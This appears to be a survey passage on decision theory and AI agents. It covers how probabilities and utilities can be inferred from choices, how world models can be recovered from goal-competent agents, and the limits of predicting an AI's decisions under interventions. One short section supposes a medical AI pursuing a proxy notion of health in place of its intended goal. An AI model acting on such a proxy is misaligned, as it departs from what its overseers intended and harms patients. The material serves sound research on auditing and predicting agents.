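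R(o) = p(s | o)Δ(s) / [p(t | o)Δ(t)].

By Bayes' rule, the odds p(s | o)/p(t | o) equal the prior odds p(s)/p(t) times the likelihood ratio p(o | s)/p(o | t), which measures how strongly the signal favors s over t. If we divide R(o) by the same ratio for a second signal o′, the prior odds and the utilities cancel:

R(o)/R(o′) = [p(o | s)/p(o | t)] / [p(o′ | s)/p(o′ | t)].

The right side measures how strongly one signal favors s over t relative to the other signal. The agent's preferences fix the left side, so the right side must be the same in every rationalization, even if their priors differ.

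For example, suppose both men think a good scan has probability 0.6 if the patient will live and 0.2 if she will die. A good scan then triples the odds of survival and a bad one halves them.

| | Smith | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of survival before the scan | 1 | 4 |
| Odds after a good scan | 3 | 12 |
| Odds after a bad scan | 0.5 | 2 |
| Worth of $100 if she lives, relative to if she dies | 1 | 0.25 |
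| R after a good scan | 3 | 3 |
| R after a bad scan | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dividing 3 by 0.5 shows that a good scan favors survival six times as strongly as a bad one. This holds for both men, even though Jones assigns odds four times as high as Smith's.

To calculate this, the observer needs each man's full preferences after a good scan and after a bad one, including preferences between bets that nobody offers him. After either result, both outcomes must still be possible and the difference between the prizes must still matter to him. If the result changed how much a man valued money, for instance because bad news made him stop caring about it, Δ would differ between the two ratios and would not cancel.

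The factor of six only compares one scan result with another. If the scan has just two possible results, they cannot both be evidence for survival, so the likelihood ratio of a good scan could be anywhere between 1 and 6. An observer who also knows the husband's preferences before the scan can divide R after a good scan by R before it, which gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 3. Preferences among plans such as "bet on survival if the scan is good, otherwise on death" also fix the weighted differences for each combination of outcome and scan result. The share of the total for survival that comes with a good scan is the probability of a good scan given survival, 0.6. Even with these preferences, the observer cannot recover the prior.

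From the policy alone, the observer can learn at most the direction in which the scan result shifts the husband's beliefs about survival. If he bets on survival after a good scan and on death after a bad one, R is at least 1 after the good scan and at most 1 after the bad one. If he also wants the money whether or not the patient survives, then in every rationalization a good scan favors survival at least as strongly as a bad one does.

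### Attempts to recover a unique probability

One way to get a single probability for each state is to choose a prize and assume it is worth the same in every state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the resulting probabilities depend on the prize. In their example, the agent can win dollars or yen, and the states are three exchange rates, at which a dollar buys 100, 125 or 150 yen. Suppose the agent values a one-dollar bet equally in all three states. If dollars have constant worth, each rate has a probability of 1/3. But the agent values a one-yen bet most at the first rate, where a yen buys the most dollars. If yen have constant worth, the same preferences give probabilities of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Both accounts satisfy Savage's postulates, but dollars and yen cannot both have constant worth while the rate between them varies.

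Karni and Schmeidler proposed asking the agent about hypothetical lotteries that determine both the prize and the state. Suppose Jones says that if his wife's chance of survival were 80 percent, he would not mind which outcome he bet on. Then $100 must be worth four times as much to him if she dies. He also finds the actual bets on the two outcomes equally attractive, so he must believe that her chance is 80 percent. Smith would give the same answer for a chance of 50 percent. The theorem requires the hypothetical preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility and to agree with the agent's actual preferences within each state. The probability is then unique if the agent cares in every state which prize he gets. The method cannot find the probability that a husband gives to his wife's death if nothing would matter to him afterwards.

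*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) uses preferences under only one hypothetical probability distribution. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, this does not guarantee a unique answer because the choice of distribution is arbitrary. A husband told to imagine a 50 percent chance that his wife will live might not fully set aside his own opinion, so a different starting figure could lead to a different result. The 1980 version avoids this because one utility function has to fit his answers for all hypothetical chances. But he must then also compare "she lives and I win $100" with "she dies and I win nothing", a choice nobody could offer him. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine a real situation of this kind, though they note that people sometimes choose between different chances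 of the same event. For example, a traveler who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the odds of surviving the journey.

Baccelli argues that if an agent cannot influence the events in question, any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. If that is right, we cannot infer such an agent's probabilities from its policy without further assumptions, however many bets the policy covers.

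Karni's 2008 theory uses only choices but requires an agent whose actions affect the probabilities, such as a patient who can diet to reduce the risk of a heart attack. The patient also bets on the outcome, for instance by buying health insurance, and can make both decisions depend on a blood test. Some bets may exactly compensate for the harm of a heart attack. A patient with such a bet has no reason to care whether the diet works, so the diet's appeal depends only on how unpleasant it is and not on the test result. The observer can therefore recognize these bets from the pattern of choices instead of assuming which prizes are worth the same in every outcome.

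The probabilities become unique because the rescaling by γ can now change behavior. Rescaled probabilities must add up to 1 for each action, so the observer has to divide by the average of γ under that action. If γ is 1.6 for a good outcome and 0.4 for a bad one, the average is 1 when the chance of a good outcome is 0.5, but 1.24 when an action raises that chance to 0.7. Dividing the values of two actions by different numbers can reverse their order. But if the actions only shift probability between two of three outcomes, the observer can still rescale the third relative to the other two without changing any choice.

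### Probabilities in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey developed a theory of expected utility that does not separate states from prizes. The agent ranks propositions, such as "she lives" and "she lives and I win $100", by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and, in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967), stated theorems on the existence and uniqueness of the probabilities and utilities.

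In this theory one set of preferences usually fits many probability functions. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets the utility of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0. If probabilities P and utilities U represent the agent's preferences, then so do

P′(A) = P(A)[1 + cU(A)] and U′(A) = aU(A)/[1 + cU(A)],

for any a above 0 and any c that keeps 1 + cU(A) positive for every proposition A. The order of preference stays the same because U′ rises whenever U does.

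Suppose that "she lives" and "she dies" each have probability 0.5, with utilities 1 and −1. With a = 1 and c = 0.6, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2 and the utilities 0.625 and −2.5. The agent's preferences therefore don't settle whether it thinks survival more likely than death. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that this holds in general, because two probability functions in Bolker's setting that rank all propositions by likelihood in the same way must be identical. An observer who also knew which propositions the agent considered more likely could therefore find the exact probabilities.

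Multiplying the two formulas gives P′(A)U′(A) = aP(A)U(A), so all representations again share the products, up to scale. In the example, the products are 0.5 and −0.5 before and after the change. Preferences fix more here than preferences over bets do, because only the single number c can change the probabilities. If two propositions have the same utility, c multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so every representation agrees on which is more likely. The range of utilities also limits c. If all utilities lie between −1.5 and 1.5, then c lies between −2/3 and 2/3, and the probability of survival lies between 1/6 and 5/6. If utilities are unbounded both above and below, c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique.

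These extra conclusions come from preferences between pieces of news, such as a husband's preference between "she lives" and "she dies", even though he cannot choose which is true. But the theory does not need the artificial gambles that Savage's theory requires, such as one that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey attributed the less precisely determined probabilities in their theory to the absence of such gambles.

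### Is state-independent utility a harmless convention?

The probabilities are not unique, but one could still use the ones that Savage's method gives, by a convention of picking the simplest rationalization. This seems harmless because all rationalizations predict the same choices among the bets in question. Steele and Stefánsson also suggest that inference to the best explanation favors treating the expected utility representation as the agent's actual beliefs and desires. But Smith and Jones both maximize expected utility, so this consideration alone cannot decide between them. Constant worth is the simpler assumption, but an observer who knows something about marriage may find Jones more plausible.

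Savage replied to Aumann by redescribing the prizes, so that "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies" count as different prizes. Each can then have the same worth wherever it occurs. But the theorem needs preferences over acts that give any prize in any state, including an act that yields "$50 and she lives" in the state in which she dies. Baccelli also objects that redescribing prizes this way makes it impossible to express state-dependent utility, although insurance economists routinely assume that the worth of money depends on health.

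The convention does no harm if the observer only wants to predict the same kind of bets. It also gives the right predictions after a scan if the observer knows how strongly the agent thinks each result favors survival, because Smith and Jones still bet alike. But Mrs. Jones wants her husband's opinion to help her decide whether to have the operation, and using the convention, she would infer 50 percent when he believes 80 percent.

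Assuming that money is worth the same to a man whether his wife lives or dies can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose that both men accept a hospital's forecast of a 90 percent chance of survival, and that each must choose between a bet that pays $100 if his wife lives and one that pays $400 if she dies. Smith values the first bet at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the second at 0.1 × 40 = 4, so he bets on survival. Jones values them at 0.9 × 6.25 = 5.625 and 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on death. An observer who made the assumption about Jones would have predicted that he would bet on survival.

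Similar errors can arise when one person designs incentives for another. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, analyze how an employer who relies on the conventional probabilities may write a contract that leads the worker to act against the employer's interest. To illustrate with the numbers for Smith and Jones, suppose a worker gets $100 if a project succeeds, cares about success only for the money, and can raise its chance by 10 percentage points through an effort that lowers utility by 0.8. If $100 adds 10 units of utility after a success, the effort adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average and is worthwhile. If $100 adds only 6.25, the effort adds 0.625 and the worker will not make it. Karni describes the same risk for insurers, who may sell a policy that customers are glad to buy but that gives them too little reason to be careful.

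## How competence at many goals fixes a model of the environment

To recover beliefs from bets, an observer has to assume something about what the prizes are worth. If the agent accepts instructions, the observer can instead give it many goals, one at a time, and assume that it does nearly as well at each as any agent could. This assumes competence but nothing about what the agent believes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the goals are long and varied enough, the observer can work out from the agent's choices how its environment works. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model of the environment, whereas this method infers the model from the policy and the goals.

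### Goals and failure rates

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees which state it is in and does not randomize.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. The observer can combine these into sequences and join sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

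The failure rate δ measures competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible P(success)).

If the best possible agent would complete a goal with probability 0.6 and δ is 0.1, this agent must complete it with probability at least 0.54.

### How an either-or goal reveals a probability

Suppose a robot in a hall gets through a stiff door with probability 0.3 each time it pushes. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can beep, then push ten times and get through at most k times, or it can flash a light, then push ten times and get through more than k times. The robot can always return to the hall and push again, so after its first action only luck matters. That first action shows which half of the goal it is pursuing.

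| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Allowed first action if δ = 0.1 | Allowed first action if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Flash | Flash |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Flash | Either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Beep | Either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Beep | Beep |

As the observer raises k, a robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 switches from flashing to beeping at k = 3, the median number of successes. If the robot is optimal, a switch at 3 means the door opens with probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a failure rate of 0.5, the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4.

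More trials give a finer estimate. Each trial takes two subgoals (push the door, then arrive on the right side of it), so t trials and the first action need a depth of 2t + 1. Let X be the number of successes and k\* the switching point. Competence implies that X is at most k\* with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and at least k\* with the same minimum probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, k\* is then within √(tP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the mean tP. Dividing by t and writing n for the depth gives Theorem 1:

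|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ = k\*/t is the estimate.

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same bound at depth 451, so even poor performance is informative if the goals are long enough. Rare transitions are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, again with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.021, about twice the probability.

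The theorem shrinks H_max, the set of environments in which a policy does well enough. With a single goal, this set could contain very different environments, as in the slot machine example. Here the set contains an environment only if the same policy has a failure rate of at most δ in it for every goal. The observer computes the estimate from the policy alone, so all these environments must lie within the error bound of the same estimate. With δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51, no two of them can differ by more than about 0.21 in the probability of any transition.

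The observer can test each transition with about n goals rather than every possible one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two alternatives suffice, such as "get through once, or fail s times in a row". The robot gets through the door with probability 0.3, while three failures in a row have probability 0.343 and four have 0.240. An optimal robot therefore prefers the failures when s is 3 and the single success when s is 4. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of getting through is between 0.276 and 0.318.

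### Goals for the next step only

Suppose instead that every goal concerns only the next step, such as "be in the next room". By Theorem 2, even an optimal agent's choices then put no limit on any single transition probability. For each goal, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to reach a target state. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good. Any pattern of choices therefore fits both an environment in which pushing always opens the door and one in which it never does.

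The choices still support comparisons, much like the umbrella inequality. If the robot pushes the door instead of pulling it, pushing must work at least as often as pulling, but both probabilities are unknown. In the repeated trials, by contrast, both halves of the goal depend on the same unknown probability, and the observer sets the threshold.

An optimal policy for a single reward function reveals little more about the environment, even if the agent plans far ahead. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the information such a policy contains about the environment, for any non-constant reward, equals the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to name one action for each state, while the environment can have 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

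In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a stronger claim, the good regulator theorem, according to which anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as the model. But the policy could prescribe the same action in every state, so a heater that is always on might count as a model of the weather.

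*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) excludes such cases by requiring a mixture of tests, some in which "yes" is clearly the right bet and others in which "no" is. Even then, yes-or-no bets show only whether a probability is above one half. The observer can estimate the probability itself by having the agent choose between the same bet and lotteries with different known chances, as in Savage's method. If K lotteries have evenly spaced chances and the agent's average regret is r, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

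### Agents that fail at some goals

Theorem 1 requires competence at every goal, so it may guarantee nothing about an agent that fails completely at even one. Richens and colleagues tested whether the recovery algorithm still works for such agents. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states, five actions and at most five possible outcomes per action. Each agent built a model of the environment from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then used it to plan. The recovery algorithm had access only to the agents' choices.

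Agents at every level of training failed completely at some goals. The algorithm nevertheless recovered the transition probabilities with these average errors:

| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals halved the error for the most experienced agents but hardly changed it for the least experienced. This is probably because the algorithm recovers the agent's own model, and longer goals cannot correct that model's mistakes.

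Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret and covers agents that randomize. Cifuentes also covers randomizing agents, but keeps the worst-case condition and requires δ < 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between beeping and flashing always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so an agent can meet a failure rate of 1/2 with choices that give no information about the environment. In the earlier case with P = 0.5, depth 51 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

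The agents in this experiment planned with explicit models, so it is perhaps unsurprising that a model could be recovered from their choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies agents trained without a model, including one that moves a simulated two-jointed arm. It extracts an accurate model of the arm from that agent after the agent has trained on only four goals, all fingertip positions. More successful agents tended to contain more accurate models. However, the method uses the agent's Q-values, which contain more information than its policy.

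Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that uniform competence is the wrong assumption for agents in large environments. They consider agents that are less than optimal and choose by the current state and goal alone. For any δ below 1, they prove, such an agent exceeds that failure rate on some goal if goals can be long enough. They therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. An agent might have to choose between getting through the door exactly r times in n pushes and exactly r + 1 times. The larger number is more likely exactly when P is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the thresholds divide the possible values of P into equal steps. Their error bound is

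|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For small failure rates, this bound is much tighter than the one in Theorem 1. In the paper's experiments, it was 0.0067 at depth 100, compared with 0.053 for Theorem 1. But its second term does not shrink as n grows. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, that term stays at about 0.03, while the bound in Theorem 1 goes to zero.

A more serious limitation is that the observer must already have a good estimate of P to certify that the agent is competent at a transition, so the method works better for auditing an agent in a known environment than for learning about an unknown one. In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent took nearly optimal routes to them. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops.

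### The true dynamics and the agent's own model

If the observer knows that the agent is competent in the real environment, the observer can compute the real transition probabilities from the agent's policy. This holds whatever the agent wants or believes, because the observer defines success. The claim is about what information the policy contains, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans with a model. An enormous table that listed the right first action for every goal would contain the same information about the probabilities.

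The observer could instead assume that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model M:

P_M(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible P_M(success)).

The proof still holds with M in place of the real environment, so the algorithm returns M to within the same error. Suppose the robot learned about the door when it was stiff, and someone has since oiled it so that it opens 90 percent of the time. The robot still switches to beeping at k = 3. The observer can correctly infer that the robot's model gives the door about a 0.3 probability of opening, but would be wrong to infer that the door actually opens that rarely.

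All rationalizations that assume the agent pursues the goals it is given, and that make it nearly optimal by its own model, therefore attribute nearly the same model to it. Savage's theorem also yields unique beliefs, but it requires a complete ranking of acts that satisfies strict axioms. Here the observer needs only the agent's choice for each goal, and the agent may plan imperfectly.

An observer cannot tell from the policy's choices alone whether the recovered model is true. Lu and colleagues prove that if a policy does badly at every goal in some set, one can construct a different environment in which it does well at all of them. An observer who assumed competence without checking could mistake that environment for the real one. To distinguish them, the observer needs evidence from outside the policy, such as a record of how often the robot actually succeeds.

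### When the agent may read the goals differently

The observer fixes the utilities by assuming that a completed goal is worth 1 to the agent and a failed one 0, however the agent completes it. Without this assumption, the observer again learns only products of probability and utility.

Suppose one robot believes the door opens with probability 0.3 and values completing a goal equally however often the door opens along the way. A second robot believes the probability is 0.5, but multiplies the value of completing the goal by 0.6 each time the door opens and by 1.4 each time it stays shut. Each opening then contributes a factor of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the second robot's expected utility, and each failure contributes 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, the same as for the first robot. The two robots therefore assign the same expected utility to every policy for every goal. Longer goals cannot distinguish them,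 because the distortion compounds with each trial. As with bets, the observer can construct such a distortion for any model that gives positive probability to the same transitions.

Simpler distortions cause smaller errors. If the robot likes beeping, so that it values goals completed after a beep four times as much as other goals, its choices satisfy the same inequalities as those of an agent with a failure rate of 0.75. Longer goals reduce the resulting error. With 1,000 pushes and a door that opens 30 percent of the time, the robot would switch at about k = 288 instead of 300.

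The robot may also have learned the wrong meaning of an instruction. If it takes "get through" to mean "stay in the hall" and gives the door a probability of 0.7, it beeps and flashes exactly like a robot that understands the instruction and gives the door 0.3. The observer can reveal the misunderstanding with a different goal, such as pushing until it gets through and then beeping, because the robot that misunderstands will beep in the hall.

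An observer who allows every possible reading of the agent's goals learns nothing about the agent's model. The agent might take each goal to mean "do what the policy prescribes", which it achieves with certainty in any environment. This reading gives each goal a copy of the greedy planner's reward function. The observer can still draw the same inferences about the real environment from an agent's record of success, because they don't depend on how the agent reads its goals.

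### Hidden conditions and memory

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it cannot see the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem for randomizing agents still holds, even if all states look the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline, so an agent can complete its trials by moving at random, without observing that it has completed them. Its only real decision is the first action, which requires knowing one probability. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know anything about the dynamics.

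Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that sees its state but not which of several versions of the environment it is in. If two versions require different actions at the same fork, an agent that does nearly optimally in both must reach the fork with different information in memory in each. For example, if the agent always reaches the fork, a wrong turn lowers its value by 0.5, and its overall value in each version is within 0.02 of the best, then it can take the wrong turn at most 4 percent of the time in each version (ignoring discounting). The distributions of its memory states at the fork can therefore overlap by at most 8 percent between the two versions. Every account of how such an agent works must include some memory of which version it is in.

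One test of this used a small simulated world in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. In one version, the "up" and "down" actions have swapped effects. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19 percent of the time, although picking an arm at random and sticking with it would have succeeded 50 percent of the time. Agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88 percent of the time, and a memoryless agent that was told which version it was in succeeded every time.

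Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each network's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, its accuracy was no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor reveals the version. After the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, the accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 percent. For the agent without memory, it stayed at 50 percent.

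Telling the versions apart does not require storing their transition probabilities. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can decode the local dynamics from memory if the memory also suffices to predict the agent's prospects on additional goals that each test a one-step prediction. In the simulated world, a decoder using one recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for always guessing the most common outcome.

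Nayebi proves a related result about agents' memories. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same sufficiently varied tests, and neither stores distinctions that the tests do not require, then their memories must be the same up to a renaming of the memory states. The second condition matters because an agent can always remember more than the tests require.

### Transition probabilities and causes

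The recovered model describes what follows each action, but it may leave out causal relations within a state. Suppose a state includes whether the street is wet and whether people are carrying umbrellas. The transition probabilities show how often these occur together after each action, but not whether one causes the other. An agent does not need this knowledge if it only has to achieve new goals in the same environment.

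An agent may need causal knowledge if someone can change its environment, for example by hosing down the street or handing out umbrellas. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

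Nayebi points out that even exact transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose a commuter has a 50% chance of arriving on time, whether by bus or on foot. Walking might succeed on exactly the days when the bus is late, or both might fail on the same days. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so competence at these goals cannot show whether a commuter who took the bus and arrived late would have been on time on foot.

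## What can be predicted about behavior in unseen situations

People have usually observed an agent's policy in only some situations, so they have to use a rationalization to predict what it will do in others. Different rationalizations may lead to different predictions, and the safest predictions are those that follow from all of them.

### Ruling out a decision under every causal model

An observer can recover transition probabilities from a competent agent's behavior, but these do not determine what the agent believes about cause and effect. Those beliefs matter when someone intervenes in the agent's environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what the observer can still predict. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility and that the observer knows the utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so only the agent's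 causal beliefs are unknown.

A structural causal model represents these beliefs. It contains a rule for computing each variable from other variables and hidden factors, and a probability distribution over the hidden factors. An intervention replaces one rule with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. For example, hosing down a street makes it wet in any weather but does not change how people decide whether to carry umbrellas.

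Bellot and colleagues call an agent "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows each of its decisions there. The observer knows these probabilities too. Grounding is plausible for a system that has trained there for a long time, but it does not determine what the agent expects if someone else fixes one of the other variables.

Let z be the value at which the intervention fixes that variable. The agent's preference gap between decisions d and d′ is

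Δ = E[Y | do(z), d] − E[Y | do(z), d′],

where Y is the utility and both averages come from the agent's own model. If the gap is positive in every model that fits the data, the agent will not choose d′. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. The AI's utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. In training, treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. It must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments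 work for each type, first in training and then with the second drug, according to two models that both fit the training data.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | What works in training | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
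| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

In the first model, treatment 1 works for 80 percent of patients who take the second drug, and treatment 0 works for 20 percent. In the second model, treatment 1 works for 40 percent of these patients, and treatment 0 works for 80 percent. An AI with the first model would keep using treatment 1, while an AI with the second model would switch to treatment 0.

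The data limit the gap between the two treatments' success rates with the second drug. The drug changes nothing for the 40 percent of patients whose blood pressure is at level 1 anyway. Treatment 1 works for all of them, so its success rate with the drug is at least 0.4, and it could be as high as 1 if the treatment also works for everyone else. Treatment 0 works for half of them, so its rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. The smallest possible gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in favor of treatment 1 and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 in favor of treatment 0. Both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The calculation is the same as in Manski's survey, with the patients at level 0 in place of the people who did not answer.

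Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this to any number of decisions and to a context c, which is whatever the agent observes before it decides. Among the training cases that follow decision d, let p be the share with both the context c and the value z, m the average utility in those cases, and q the share in which the variable has some value other than z. Write p′, m′ and q′ for the same quantities after d′. The observer can rule out d′ exactly when, for some other decision d,

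mp / (p + q) > (m′p′ + q′) / (p′ + q′).

The left side is the lowest utility that d could have in any model that fits, and the right side is the highest that d′ could have. The agent is certain to avoid d′ only if the left side is greater than the right.

Without a context, both denominators equal 1, so p and p′ must add up to more than 1 before the observer can rule anything out. In the medical example they add up to 0.8, so no record of recoveries could have made the AI predictable. Suppose instead that 95 percent of patients were already at level 1, and that treatment 1 worked for 80 percent of them and treatment 0 for 40 percent. With the second drug, treatment 1 would then have a success rate of at least 0.76 and treatment 0 a rate of at most 0.43, so every grounded AI with this goal would choose treatment 1.

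Data from other environments can also narrow the limits. If an intervention will fix both blood pressure and diet, and the AI is also grounded in a trial that fixed diet alone, the observer can calculate limits from each environment and use the tighter ones. An assumption about causes may narrow the limits even more. If nothing affects both blood pressure and recovery, patients at level 1 in training are representative of how all patients would respond at that level. The success rates with the second drug are then 1 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 0, and the AI will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version of this assumption, which applies only within groups of patients, also narrows the limits.

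### Unspecified changes, errors and proxy goals

So far the agent has known exactly what would change, but in Theorem 3 it learns only that the rule for some variable will be different. The agent could believe that the new rule makes either decision a complete success and the other a complete failure. The smallest possible gap between any two decisions is therefore −1, whatever the training data, so the observer can never rule out a decision.

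Behavior is easier to predict if the agent and the observer know how common each context is after the change. In a variant of the medical example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90 percent of patients are at level 1, compared with 40 percent in training. For patients at level 1, the gap in favor of treatment 1 is at least 1 − 1.4/0.9, or about −0.56, and the gap in favor of treatment 0 is at least −1. At 100 percent, these limits would be −0.4 and −0.8, the same as with the second drug. Bellot and colleagues note that these limits are not always the tightest possible, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

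The limits also loosen if the agent's beliefs about training are slightly wrong. Bellot and colleagues let the agent's probability for any event differ from the true one by up to 0.1. They sampled distributions within this range and found minimum gaps of −0.55 and −0.88. Sampling can miss the extremes, which are −0.6 and −0.9 if the agent may be wrong about both treatments at once. If the agent also ignores small differences in utility, the gap must exceed some threshold before the observer can rule out a decision.

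An AI may have learned to pursue something that only correlates with its intended goal. Suppose the medical AI has its own notion of health, and at least 90 percent of the patients at level 1 who recover by the official measure also count as healthy by the AI's notion. The observer doesn't know how the AI classifies patients who don't recover. The minimum gaps then fall to 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions of health are related, both fall to −1. The observer needs to know this relation only in training, because the limits already allow for any relation outside it.

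### What the agent thinks is fair or harmful

Some of an agent's beliefs concern what would have happened to the same people under other circumstances. By one standard, an AI's decision about a person is fair if the AI expects the same utility from it as it would if that person had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues call the difference between these two expectations the perceived fairness gap. The data determine the expectation for the person's actual group but do not constrain the other, because nobody ever observes the same person as a member of another group.

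If decisions about people in one group turn out well 70 percent of the time, the fairness gap can be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the percentage, this range is 1 wide and contains 0, so an observer can never show from behavior that an AI thinks its decisions are unfair, or that it thinks they are even approximately fair.

Behavior reveals more about perceived harm. A decision harms a patient in this sense if the patient would have recovered under some default treatment but does not recover under the one the AI chose. Let a be the recovery rate under the default and b the rate under the chosen treatment. The share of patients who are harmed must then lie between

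max{0, a − b} and min{a, 1 − b}.

In the medical example, the recovery rates in training are 60 percent with treatment 1 and 40 percent with treatment 0. Every grounded AI therefore believes that giving treatment 0 instead of treatment 1 harms between 20 and 60 percent of patients, and that the opposite choice harms between 0 and 40 percent. Such intervals are never more than 50 percentage points wide, and they shrink to a point if either treatment always works or never does. The theorem as printed in the paper has b where its definition of harm requires 1 − b.

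### Identified choices without identified payoffs

Economists have studied the case in which the observer knows how the environment works but not the agent's payoffs. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people or firms that repeatedly choose among a few options, with some random variation in what each option is worth to them. Under the usual assumption about this variation, they choose with the same probabilities as an entropy-maximizing agent, so their payoffs have the same ambiguity, with one free number for each state. Economists nevertheless use these models to predict the effects of new policies. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) determines when all the payoffs that fit the data lead to the same prediction.

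Suppose a firm has one chance to enter a market and does so with probability 73 percent, which means entering is worth 1 more to it than staying out. Entry may cost 4 and bring later profits worth 5, or cost 1 and bring later profits worth 2. The table compares two policies.

| | Cost 4, profits 5 | Cost 1, profits 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 73% | 73% |
| Grant of 1 for entering | 88% | 88% |
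| Subsidy of half the entry cost | 95% | 82% |

An observer can predict the effect of the grant without knowing the cost, because the grant adds a known amount to a known difference. The subsidy adds half of the cost, which the observer doesn't know, so its effect depends on which explanation is right.

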